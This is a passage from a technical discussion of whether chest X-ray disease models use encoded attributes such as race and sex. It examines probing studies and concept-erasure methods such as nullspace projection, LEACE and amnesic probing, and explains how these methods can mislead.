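Training only on White patients cannot have rewarded a network for telling racial groups apart, and the ImageNet network was never trained on X-rays. Yet race can be predicted from either network's embedding about as well as from the full disease model's. Even random weights preserve much of the signal, because they scramble the image without discarding all of it. The results for sex were similar, with an AUROC above 0.90 for the ImageNet backbone, the disease model trained on everyone, and one trained only on men.

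Race and sex can also be predicted from the features of newer backbones. Askari and Golnari probed three of them on CheXpert. For race, the AUROC averaged over the groups was 0.76 for DINOv2, which was trained on everyday photographs, and 0.78 for RAD-DINO, which was trained on chest X-rays. For sex, the AUROCs were 0.98 and 1.00. BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text, scored lower than DINOv2 on both, with 0.68 for race and 0.89 for sex.

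Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found the same thing in language models, with tighter control over what the task required. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), they trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, 69,652 of the original 392,702. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it could not help with the task. The researchers then probed the networks for tense, using separate sentences in which it did vary.

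One network reads each sentence in both directions and averages the results. After it was trained only on past-tense pairs, a probe could identify tense from its sentence representations with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. After training on an equally large sample of mixed pairs, the figure was 82.9%. For whether the subject of the sentence was singular or plural, the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%. The past-tense network did the main task slightly better than the other on a test set of past-tense pairs, so training without variation in tense had not hurt its performance there.

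Much of the information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers for individual words that another program had learned from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same kind of network from random word embeddings and trained it on the full data, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Pretraining on photographs may do something similar for X-ray models. But even with random word embeddings, the probe was almost equally accurate whether or not the training data had required tense.

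Another experiment used an artificial task to test whether a network would retain pure noise. The network received pairs of strings made of the letters a and b and had to say whether both began with the same letter. A random half of the strings also contained an irrelevant letter c. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information but solved the main task equally well, which suggests that spare capacity partly explains why networks retain it.

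Image networks also encode information irrelevant to their task before any training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. In an untrained AlexNet network, a linear probe on the last convolutional layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing. Training the network to recognise one letter made that letter easier to decode and the other harder, though the other could still be decoded well above chance. Because training only partly removes irrelevant information, we should expect a probe for an irrelevant feature to succeed.

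Disease models may still use race. Race correlates with several disease labels, whereas tense was useless by design in the past-tense data. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* concludes from the match between the disease model and the ImageNet baseline that racial shortcut learning occurred "only to a minor degree, if at all". This again draws a conclusion about use from encoding alone. The disease head could put weight on race information that the backbone would have carried anyway, as the tilted head does in the worked example. The match is slight evidence against use, because training tends to strengthen the features it rewards and the race signal did not get stronger. But it is mainly evidence that disease training did not add race information to the backbone.

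### Looking for race in the disease scores

Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs of aligned outputs by training a multitask network to predict disease, sex and race together, with one backbone and a separate head for each. The network detected disease no better than the ordinary disease models. Its AUROC for pleural effusion was 0.86 on CheXpert and 0.90 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the ordinary models, and the result for "no finding" was similar. If race and sex were useful for detecting disease, a backbone forced to represent them clearly should have detected it better.

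Supplying the labels may have added nothing because the ordinary model was already using race and sex. The paper raises this objection and replies that, if so, a probe on the ordinary model should predict the attributes about as well as the multitask network does. The probe's AUROC was lower by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex. This is a fair reply to the idea that the ordinary model fully represented race, but it does not exclude the use of a partial representation, since a weakly encoded attribute can still have a large weight in the head.

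AUROC is also not very sensitive to the most likely kind of use. A model that used race to estimate prevalence would lower Black patients' effusion scores by a roughly constant amount. This would change the error rates at a common threshold, but the AUROC would stay the same within each group and might hardly change overall. In Glocker and colleagues' tables, the multitask network on MIMIC-CXR had a lower true positive rate for effusion in Black patients than the ordinary model (0.74 versus 0.79), and a lower false positive rate (0.11 versus 0.15). For White patients, both rates were slightly higher. One would expect this pattern if the multitask network made some use of race. However, it could also be ordinary variation between training runs, which the study's confidence intervals do not cover, and it does not prove that the original disease model used race.

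Next they examined the embeddings directly with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They plotted 3,000 CheXpert patients, 1,000 from each racial group, along the first four directions, and coloured the points by disease, sex, race and age. The patients came from a test set resampled so that the racial groups matched in age and disease prevalence.

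In the disease model, the first direction separated patients with effusion from those with no finding. The plots showed no obvious pattern for sex or race, but younger patients clustered with "no finding", which is unsurprising because age correlates strongly with disease. In the multitask network, sex dominated the first direction, disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mostly in the third and fourth. Glocker and colleagues argue that, because the directions are at right angles, the tasks may share features without their outputs being aligned.

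The argument is weaker than it looks, because principal component analysis produces directions at right angles whatever the data, and the head can put weight on any of them. A feature can also strongly affect the output but barely show up in a plot of the leading directions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to output two features of its input, one simple and one complicated. It got both right every time on new data. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variation and the complicated one about 5%. Plots of the leading directions showed clear clusters for the simple feature and almost nothing for the complicated one. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), which studied models trained on images paired with text, likewise found no clear pattern for sensitive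 attributes in the plots, although some probes could detect all of them.

Glocker and colleagues were aware that plots miss subtle effects, and added Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. For two groups of patients, this test takes every possible cut-off, compares the share of each group that falls below it, and records the largest difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both groups had the same distribution. They applied the test to the principal directions and also to the disease scores before the sigmoid. The scores are more informative here because they depend on the head. The p-values for the scores, adjusted for the number of tests, were:

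| Score | White and Asian | Asian and Black | Black and White | Male and female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", disease model | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Effusion, disease model | 1.00 | <0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.24 |
| "No finding", multitask network | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.00085 |
| Effusion, multitask network | 0.75 | 0.00017 | 0.018 | 0.034 |

In the disease model, four of the six comparisons between racial groups were significant at the 0.05 level. Black patients had a different distribution of effusion scores from both other groups, and Asian patients had a different distribution of "no finding" scores. The embeddings also differed between racial groups. Along the first principal direction, only Asian and Black patients differed significantly from each other (p = 0.019). Along the second, which also separated the two disease labels to some extent, Black patients differed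 from both other groups (p < 0.0001 for both).

The disease model's scores did not differ significantly between the sexes, even though a probe could read sex from the model with an AUROC above 0.90. Sex is therefore this study's best example of an attribute that is strongly encoded but has no visible effect on the scores. When the researchers supplied sex labels in training, both scores differed between the sexes.

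The tests for race compare different patients without holding everything else fixed, so they cannot show that the model used race. Even after the groups are matched on age and prevalence, they canv differ in how severe the disease is, how the X-ray was taken, and how reliable the labels are. Equal distributions across groups also do not prove that a model ignores an attribute. Datta and colleagues imagine a retailer that advertises baby products to customers who appear to be pregnant, and disguises this by sending the same advertisements to other customers who never look at them. Receiving the advertisements is then uncorrelated with pregnancy, but the program still relies on an inference about pregnancy.

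Glocker and colleagues concluded that they "could not find strong evidence" of direct or indirect use of race, but that the tests suggested some association, which leaves the question open for race. Their experiments show that probes cannot settle whether a model uses race. Their preference for shared features over aligned outputs is based mostly on plots in which a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

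### Which premise fails

The argument that a model uses an attribute because it encodes it rests on three premises: that a probe can recover the attribute, that the head has access to everything in the embedding, and that training favours any information that correlates with the label. The first two are true of these models, but the third is false as stated, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

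A model may not use an attribute even if it correlates with the label, because training rewards information only for what it adds to the rest of the embedding. In the worked example, the head (1, 1) already predicts the disease perfectly from d, so using a could not remove any errors, even if most sick patients belonged to one group. Hermann and Lampinen tested a similar situation by training networks on pictures in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour, and at some layers of AlexNet, training made shape harder to decode than it had been before.

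Race can improve a prediction when the evidence of disease is imperfect. In the MIMIC-CXR sample, 27% of White patients and 16% of Black patients have effusion, so the odds are about half as high for Black patients. Suppose that effusion looks the same on an X-ray whatever the patient's race, and that a White patient with a particular image has a 50% chance of having it. The best estimate for a Black patient with the same image would then be 34%. If the image were clear enough to put the White patient's chance at 99%, the estimate for the Black patient would be 98%. Using race therefore helps considerably with ambiguous images and negligibly with clear ones. The benefit is smaller still if the embedding also reveals age, which may account for some of the difference in prevalence.

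How easily a feature can be learned also affects whether a network uses it. In some experiments by Hermann and Lampinen, an easily extracted but weakly predictive feature suppressed a more predictive one that was harder to extract. If race were easier to extract from an X-ray than disease, a network might rely on race more than the figures above would justify. The 2021 preprint by Glocker and colleagues stated that under this assumption a model was "very likely" to learn shortcuts, while the published article mentions only concerns that it may. Neither version shows that race is easier to extract than disease.

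A more plausible version of the third premise is that training favours information that is easy enough to learn and improves predictions given the rest of the embedding. But a probe for race provides no evidence that race meets either condition in a particular model.

### Whether use requires encoding

Glocker and colleagues are right, in one sense, that encoding is at least necessary for use. If the embedding contains no information about the attribute, the head cannot respond to it. But researchers only have the result of a particular probe at a particular layer, and the choice of either can mislead them.

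A probe may be too weak to detect an attribute that the model encodes, as with the chest X-ray models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. One probe assigned each patient to the most common racial group among the patients with the most similar embeddings, and it did little better than chance for almost all the models. A linear probe also failed on some of them, but a probe with hidden layers could still predict race.

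The other possibility is that an earlier layer used the attribute and left no trace of it in the layer being probed. Suppose an early layer holds a measure of how abnormal the lungs look. The measure is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for four patients in group A. It is 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for four patients in group B, whose X-rays come from a machine that makes lungs look slightly worse. The next layer labels patients positive above 0.5 in group A and above 0.7 in group B, and passes on only that label. Two patients in each group are positive, so the labels are distributed identically and no probe can recover the group from them. Yet a patient with a value of 0.6 is positive in group A and negative in group B, so the network has used the group.

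Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, observed something similar in a vision transformer they trained to count between one and ten simple objects. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. An additional summary token supplies the final answer. To test what the network used, they ran it on two images, copied a token from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and checked whether the answer changed. They also trained linear probes to read the count from individual tokens.

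Researchers copied tokens from a model's run on an image with two objects into its run on an image with one. In the middle layers, copying the token of an object present in both images changed the answer from one to two, even though probes could recover the count from such tokens only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer had any effect. Probes could recover the count from the summary token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in layers near the end.

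The images were artificial, and the middle-layer tokens did contain some trace of the count. The probes also read one token at a time, so they would miss information spread across several. Even so, Huang and Chang show that the layers where a probe works best need not be the layers where the model uses the information.

This matters for attempts to make disease models fair by hiding the attribute. Glocker and colleagues describe adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the attribute from the embedding while the first is trained to prevent this. In the example with groups A and B, the separate cut-offs make the group unreadable afterwards. Similarly, a network trained adversarially could learn to use race in its early layers to remove it from the last one. A probe on the final embedding would then fail to detect race, and the training would appear to have worked.

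## Testing use by removing the attribute

If a disease head uses a patient's sex, race or age, removing that information from the embedding should change the head's scores. This test is called an ablation. It is informative only if the procedure removes only the attribute, and the standard procedures don't do this when the attribute is correlated with the disease.

### Four erasure methods

The methods below are designed for linear erasure, which stops linear probes from recovering an attribute. Each needs a sample of embeddings z from patients whose attribute the researcher knows. The formulas are for an attribute with two values, which keeps them short.

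Iterative nullspace projection comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It starts with a linear probe with weights v and subtracts the part of each embedding that lies along v:

z′ = z − v(v·z)/(v·v)

Now v·z′ is 0 for every patient, so this probe can no longer tell them apart. A new probe often can, because several directions may each carry some of the information. The procedure therefore trains another probe on the altered embeddings, removes its direction too, and continues until no probe does better than always guessing the more common group. Each round removes one dimension from the embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings, and a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

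Mean projection needs only one step. It takes the difference g between the mean embeddings of the two groups and removes that direction:

z′ = z − g(g·z)/(g·g)

Mean projection removes the direction between the mean embeddings of two groups, so that both groups have the same mean. With more than two groups, it removes one direction per group. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared it with 35 rounds of nullspace projection and found that it kept linear classifiers from recovering the attribute about as well, while changing the rest of the word embeddings less.

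Residualization, which Kim and colleagues applied to chest X-ray embeddings, treats each entry of the embedding as something to predict from the attribute and keeps only the prediction error. Let aᵢ be patient i's attribute minus its average, and zᵢ the patient's embedding. Then

b = Σaᵢzᵢ / (Σaᵢ² + λ)

zᵢ′ = zᵢ − aᵢb

With λ = 0, this is ordinary regression. Ridge residualization uses a positive λ, which shrinks b and makes it more stable when several overlapping attributes are removed together, but a fraction λ/(Σaᵢ² + λ) of the covariance between embedding and attribute remains. Residualization also requires the attribute of every patient whose embedding it alters, whereas the other methods need it only for the patients used in fitting.

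The fourth method, least-squares concept erasure, comes from *LEACE* (2023) and goes by that acronym. Let m be the mean embedding of all patients and C the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. Put h = C⁻¹g. For two groups, the method reduces to

z′ = z − g(h·(z − m))/(h·g)

The weights of the best least-squares linear probe for the attribute are proportional to h. LEACE therefore moves each embedding along g, as mean projection does, but the distance depends on how strongly that probe assigns the patient to one group.

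After this step the two groups have the same mean embedding. *LEACE* proves that equal means are necessary and sufficient for linear erasure, meaning that no linear predictor of the attribute can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. Researchers normally train linear probes with convex losses. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group of patients is at least as high as it would be if each patient had the group's mean embedding. If the means are equal, the predictor would then give everyone the same output, so it can't do better than the best constant guess.

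Many transformations stop a linear classifier from predicting the attribute from the embeddings, including one that sets every embedding to zero. Among those that multiply the embedding by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by mean squared distance. The same formula is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, even one that ignores most directions, such as a distance that counts only the change in a particular linear head's score. LEACE therefore also changes the scores of any fixed linear head as little, in mean square, as a transformation of this kind can.

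These guarantees hold for the patients used in fitting. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that on new patients, the squared difference remaining between the group means grows with the number of entries in the embedding and shrinks with the number of patients in the fitting sample. LEACE reduces a probe to chance on the fitting sample by construction, so that result is not evidence that the erasure worked.

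### Amnesic probing

In the best-known ablation study of this kind, *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict a word. They erased one property at a time from the final embedding with nullspace projection, passed the result to BERT's existing word-prediction layer, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the experiments below, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

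They added two controls. Removing dozens or hundreds of directions will damage almost any model, so they also removed the same number of random directions. If that did as much harm, they counted the result as no evidence of use. The other control addressed the worry that erasure also takes out features that merely correlate with the property. They attached the true label to the erased embedding, as a list of 32 adjustable numbers for each possible value, and retrained the layer that followed. If accuracy recovered, loss of the property was enough to account for the damage. These are the results, in percent:

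| Property | Linear probe | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal | After restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
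| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe could tell where phrases began and ended with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing that information slightly improved word-prediction accuracy, which stayed at about 94%. Fine-grained part of speech was not much easier to decode, but erasing it cut word-prediction accuracy to 12%, compared with 56% when random directions were erased. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with how much erasing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy (p = 0.87), although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

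BERT encodes phrase boundaries but hardly uses them, though the result depends on the setting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as in its original training, accuracy before removal was 57.7%. Erasing the start of phrases lowered it by 0.8 points and erasing the end by 1.5, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point each time. BERT seems to make a little use of phrase boundaries when it has to predict a hidden word.

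The grammatical-relation result is much less convincing. BERT's embedding has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, which Elazar and colleagues take as a sign that the procedure had also removed unrelated features.

The restored-label control returns the label and retrains the layer at the same time, so a recovery in accuracy may come from either. Adding labels without erasing anything raised accuracy by three or four points over the original model, which is why several figures in the last column exceed 94%.

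### A repeat with gentler methods

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared erasure methods. Word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before erasure. The table gives the accuracy after erasure, in percent, and the brackets show the accuracy after erasing an equal number of random directions.

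| Property | Nullspace projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases. Under the original study's rules, those two results are not evidence that the model uses the property. One of them is for fine part of speech, which had passed the control in 2020. Erasing it took 765 directions in the repeat, up from 585 in the original study. Removing that many random directions left so few dimensions that accuracy fell to 5%, compared with 56% in the original.

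Mean projection and LEACE passed the control for all three properties. They removed only 12 to 45 directions, and removing the same number at random lowered accuracy by less than half a point. They also erased the properties about as thoroughly. The accuracy of a probe for fine part of speech fell from about 90% to between 16 and 17%, close to the 13% from always guessing the most common tag. After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels, accuracy was close to 97% with either method for all three properties.

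BERT's word prediction evidently depends on directions related to part of speech, but how much is much less certain. Erasing fine part of speech lowered its score by 82 points in the original study, 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. *LEACE* reports a similar spread for larger language models. Erasing part of speech from every layer of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.26 with an older method that ignores correlations between features. An ablation measures the effect of a particular erasure procedure, and some of that effect comes from damage to other information.

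### How erasure can raise a false alarm

Gentler methods do not solve the problem of correlated attributes. In the two-feature example above, the embedding was (d + a, d − a), and a head with weights (1, 1) computed 2d, which does not depend on the group a. Suppose the groups are equally large, and 75% of patients with a = +1 are sick, compared with 25% of those with a = −1. The mean of d within each group is then 0.5a, so the groups' mean embeddings are (1.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0.5), which differ by g = (3, −1).

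To apply mean projection, note that g·z = 3(d + a) − (d − a) = 2d + 4a, and g·g = 10. The altered embedding is

z′ = (0.4d − 0.2a, 1.2d − 0.6a)

and the fixed head, which adds the two entries, now gives 1.6d − 0.8a. LEACE gives the embedding (d − 0.5a, d − 0.5a) and the score 2d − a. Its mean squared change to the embedding is smaller, at 2.5 compared with 2.8, but the outcome is the same in kind. A head that ignored the group now depends on it.

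| d | a | Share of patients | Original score | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 12.5% | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| −1 | +1 | 12.5% | −2 | −2.4 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | 37.5% | −2 | −0.8 | −1 |

With the threshold at 1.5, the original head detects every sick patient. After either kind of erasure, it misses all the sick patients with a = +1, who are three quarters of the sick patients. An auditor who saw the true positive rate fall from 1 to 0.25 would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on the attribute. An auditor who used AUROC would not make this mistake, because every sick patient still scores above every healthy one and the AUROC stays at 1. But AUROC would not detect real use here either. The tilted head from the earlier example, with weights (1.2, 0.8), does use the attribute, and its AUROC is also 1 before and after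 erasure.

Mean projection and LEACE move an embedding by a multiple of g, the difference between the groups' mean embeddings. The score of a linear head with weights w therefore changes by a multiple of w·g, which is the difference between the groups' mean scores. So the scores change if and only if the groups had different mean scores to begin with. The same is true of residualization, where b points along g. For a linear head and two groups, all three methods therefore give the same yes-or-no answer as comparing the mean scores. A good disease head will usually give a higher mean score to the group with more disease. In the MIMIC-CXR sample, the label for pleural effusion is more common among White patients than among Black patients, so we should expect erasing race to change the effusion scores even if the head makes no use of race.

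The test can also pass a head that uses the attribute. A head with weights (0.5, 1.5) computes 2d − a, so it uses the attribute. But it lowers the sicker group's scores by just enough to make the two groups' averages equal, so erasure doesn't change its scores and the head passes.

LEACE can change the scores more when the embedding encodes the attribute weakly than when it encodes it strongly, even if the model's use of the attribute is the same. For a given covariance between score and attribute, the mean squared change in a fixed linear head's score is inversely proportional to the share of the attribute's variation that a linear probe can explain. In the example, the probe explains all of the variation and the mean squared change is 1. If the embedding contained only d, a probe could predict the group only through the disease and would explain a quarter of the variation. LEACE would then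 have to remove d entirely, and the mean squared change would be 4.

He and colleagues prove a general version of the false alarm. Suppose the disease is more common in one group, and an embedding has undergone linear erasure. Then no linear score can both separate sick from healthy patients on average and have the same average in both groups among patients with the same diagnosis. If a score's average depended only on the diagnosis, it would be higher in the group with more disease, but erasure makes every linear score's average equal in the two groups.

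Nullspace projection can be worse. In the example, its first probe has weights (1, −1), and removing that direction leaves (d, d), so the head still gives the correct score of 2d. But d predicts the group with 75% accuracy, which is better than guessing, so the procedure continues and removes d in the next round. Every patient's score then becomes 0.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found this pattern in text classifiers. They trained "clean" classifiers on data in which the attribute never varied, so using it could not improve accuracy during training. They then ran nullspace projection while holding the classifiers fixed. One classifier judged the sentiment of tweets, and the attribute to remove was the writer's race. Its accuracy fell below 60% when race and sentiment were correlated in the data used for removal.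 Another classifier, which judged whether one sentence contradicts another, fell to chance accuracy once the researchers had removed information about negation words, except when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

A network can put some weight on a feature that never varied in training, so these classifiers may still have used the attribute. To test this directly, Kumar and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could edit the text. The classifier had to detect number words, and the unwanted attribute was sentence length. Partway through the removal, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 0.25, more than it had before the removal began, so stopping early produced a classifier that depended more on the attribute.

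They also proved that better probes would not necessarily help. Even if some features identify the attribute perfectly, a probe trained to maximize the margin between the groups may also put weight on disease features if they help separate the hardest cases. Removing the probe's direction then damages the disease information.

The controls from amnesic probing would not detect the false alarm. Removing one random direction from an embedding of 1,024 entries usually has almost no effect, so removing a direction correlated with the disease will look important by comparison. The control that restores the attribute labels fails too. A retrained head can recover 2d exactly from d − 0.5a and the true value of a, which would seem to confirm that a was the missing information.

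A better approach is to erase the differences between groups among patients with the same diagnosis. Ravfogel and colleagues had already suggested training each probe on patients from a single class. He and colleagues developed a version of LEACE that removes the group difference within every class at once. In the example, it turns the embedding into (1.5d, 0.5d), which gives the right answer for all three heads. The innocent head (1, 1) still gives 2d, the tilted head's output changes from 2d + 0.4a to 2.2d, and the output of the head (0.5, 1.5) changes from 2d − a to 1.5d.

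He and colleagues designed the method to protect patients' privacy when hospitals share embeddings, and tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The disease was pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. After ordinary LEACE, a model using only the erased embedding predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone would have, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The version that works within each diagnosis recovered most of the accuracy for pneumothorax that linear models had lost under ordinary LEACE.

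This test requires diagnosis labels as well as attribute labels, and errors in either will affect the result. Erasing race within each diagnosis will also partly erase anything that still correlates with race there, such as age, and that may be why the scores change.

### Keeping the old head or training a new one

After erasing an attribute, researchers can run the original prediction head on the altered embeddings (a fixed-head test) or train a new head on them (a retrained-head test). A fixed-head test measures whether the existing model's head responds to the erased part of the embedding. A retrained-head test measures whether a new head could predict as well without that part.

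Testing the original head and testing a retrained one can give different results. Suppose a head uses sex to adjust for body size, and the embedding also contains a direct measure of body size. When sex is removed, the original head loses accuracy, but a retrained head can switch to the direct measure and lose none. The retrained head's accuracy doesn't show that the original model ignored sex. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* criticizes earlier critiques of erasure on this point, because they mostly concerned whether a model could learn to use the property again, not whether it was already using it.

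*LEACE* compares the two tests on short biographies, where a linear head predicts a person's profession from BERT's embedding. It measures fairness as the root mean square, over professions, of the gap in true positive rate between men and women.

| Head | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before erasing gender | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Original, after erasing gender | 77.3% | 0.084 |
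| Retrained after erasing gender | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Retraining the head recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to erasure, but it brought back most of the gap that erasure had removed. The theorem of He and colleagues may explain why the gap returned even though the new head had no linear access to gender over the whole dataset. Erasure makes the average embeddings of men and women equal over all professions combined, but it leaves differences within individual professions that a new head can use.

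The same thing happens in the two-feature example. After LEACE, both entries of the embedding are d − 0.5a, so any linear head that can still detect the disease depends on a. A retrained head has an AUROC of 1, and a researcher might report that the model does not need the attribute, even though the new head uses it more than the old one did.

Retraining also eliminates some differences between methods. For a two-valued attribute, mean projection and LEACE remove the same direction g and differ only in where they move the embeddings. He and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that a linear head retrained to its optimum without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either method. LEACE's smaller change to the embeddings therefore matters mainly when the head is kept fixed.

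### What linear erasure leaves behind

Linear erasure can leave much information that nonlinear probes can find. After Ravfogel and colleagues reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a small network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the same word embeddings with 85.0% accuracy. In the two-feature example, the score after LEACE is 1 or −3 for patients with a = +1 and 3 or −1 for those with a = −1. A linear probe cannot use this score to identify a patient's group, but a nonlinear probe can do so for every patient.

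Residualization can even add information about the group. Suppose the embedding contained only d, which predicts the group with 75% accuracy. Subtracting the part of d predicted from a leaves d − 0.5a, which has a different value for each combination of disease and group. A nonlinear probe could then predict the group without error, because the subtraction added the patient's true group to the embedding while removing the linear association.

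A head with a hidden layer, like some of those tested by Askari and Golnari, may respond to traces of the attribute that linear erasure cannot remove, so an unchanged score does not show that the head ignores the attribute. A linear head is less able to use these traces. After erasure, its average score must be the same in both groups, but the spread of the scores may still differ, and so may the share of each group above a threshold.

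*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to go further by replacing the linear probe with a neural network. Let f(z) be the probe's score for the attribute, which is 0 when the probe is undecided, and let ∇f be the direction in which that score rises fastest at z. Each step moves the embedding to where a straight-line approximation of the probe would be undecided:

z′ = z − f(z)∇f/(∇f·∇f)

This is one round of nullspace projection if f is linear, but if f is nonlinear, the direction it removes varies from patient to patient. The guarantee is weaker than LEACE's, because an attribute hidden from one network may still be visible to another. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

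Erasing an attribute from the final embedding also cannot detect use in earlier layers, as in the example of the network with a separate cut-off for each group. *LEACE* proposes erasing the attribute from every layer in turn, starting with the first and refitting the eraser each time on the values altered by the earlier erasures. It used this method to measure the effect of part of speech on LLaMA.

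### Changing the attribute instead of removing it

An erased embedding may not correspond to any possible input, because every patient has an age and every English noun is singular or plural. In the two-feature example, the backbone produces only (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) and (−2, 0), but after LEACE the head receives embeddings such as (0.5, 0.5). A head with hidden layers might respond to these unfamiliar embeddings in ways that reveal little about its normal behaviour. The alternative is to give the embedding the opposite value of the attribute, which is closer to the definition of use.

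*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* compared removing a property with reversing it. The task was to choose the singular or plural form of a verb, as in "the boy with the keys locks the door". The researchers intervened on whether BERT's embedding marked the subject ("boy") as singular or plural, and checked whether this also changed the embedding's information about the nearby noun ("keys"). They trained separate probes to measure completeness, which is how fully the intervention changed the intended property, and selectivity, which is how well it preserved the other property. Both are measured from 0 to 1. Hewitt and Liang used "selectivity" to mean something different.

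In BERT's final layer, nullspace projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep uses the same kind of linear probes, but moves each embedding across their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Nonlinear methods that reversed the property were also fairly complete, at 0.73 to 0.89, but scored only about 0.4 for selectivity. In layers 1 to 9, however, the nonlinear methods had the best balance of the two scores. No method was reliable in every layer.

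Some of the difference may come from how completeness is measured. For an erased property, completeness requires that the probes favor no value of the property for any embedding, but the probes were not trained on erased embeddings. The study acknowledges this and argues that the difficulty lies in the idea of an embedding without the property. The comparison also left out mean projection and LEACE. But even the best method in the final layer disturbed the information about the other noun, although the task had only two properties to keep apart. Race would have to be kept apart from many more, including age, scanner settings and disease.

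### Editing the image

A researcher can also edit the image and run the whole network again. This avoids the unfamiliar embeddings, as long as the edited image looks realistic, and it tests whether any layer uses the attribute. It works well for features with a definite location in the image. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes earlier work in which adding skin markings to close-up photographs of skin lesions could reverse a network's diagnosis.

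*DDxBasis* (2026), which explains the decisions of classifiers built on frozen backbones, includes a similar test on chest X-rays. Some films are slightly rotated, which leaves black corners in the image. To measure how much the ranking of patients depended on rotation, the researchers compared pairs in which rotation favoured the right answer with pairs in which it favoured the wrong one. The AUROC gap was 0.046, just below the 0.05 threshold for reliance they had set in advance. For the view from which the X-ray was taken, the gap was 0.225. They then filled the corners with the brightness of the film's border, which reduced the black area from 4.6% to 0.2% of the film. The rotation gap stayed about the same, at 0.051, so the classifier was not using the black corners, and something else about the rotated films must account for the gap.

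A direct edit ruled out a cue that an association had suggested. Race is harder to test this way because its signal in chest X-rays is spread across the image, leaving no single feature to edit. An image generator could learn to turn X-rays from one group into plausible X-rays from another, but because it would learn from real patients, it might also alter correlates of race. A change in the disease score could then be due to those correlates. An edit for sex is easier to picture because breast tissue casts a visible shadow, but that shadow also overlaps the lungs and can hide or imitate disease.

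## Disease models in which strongly encoded attributes contribute little

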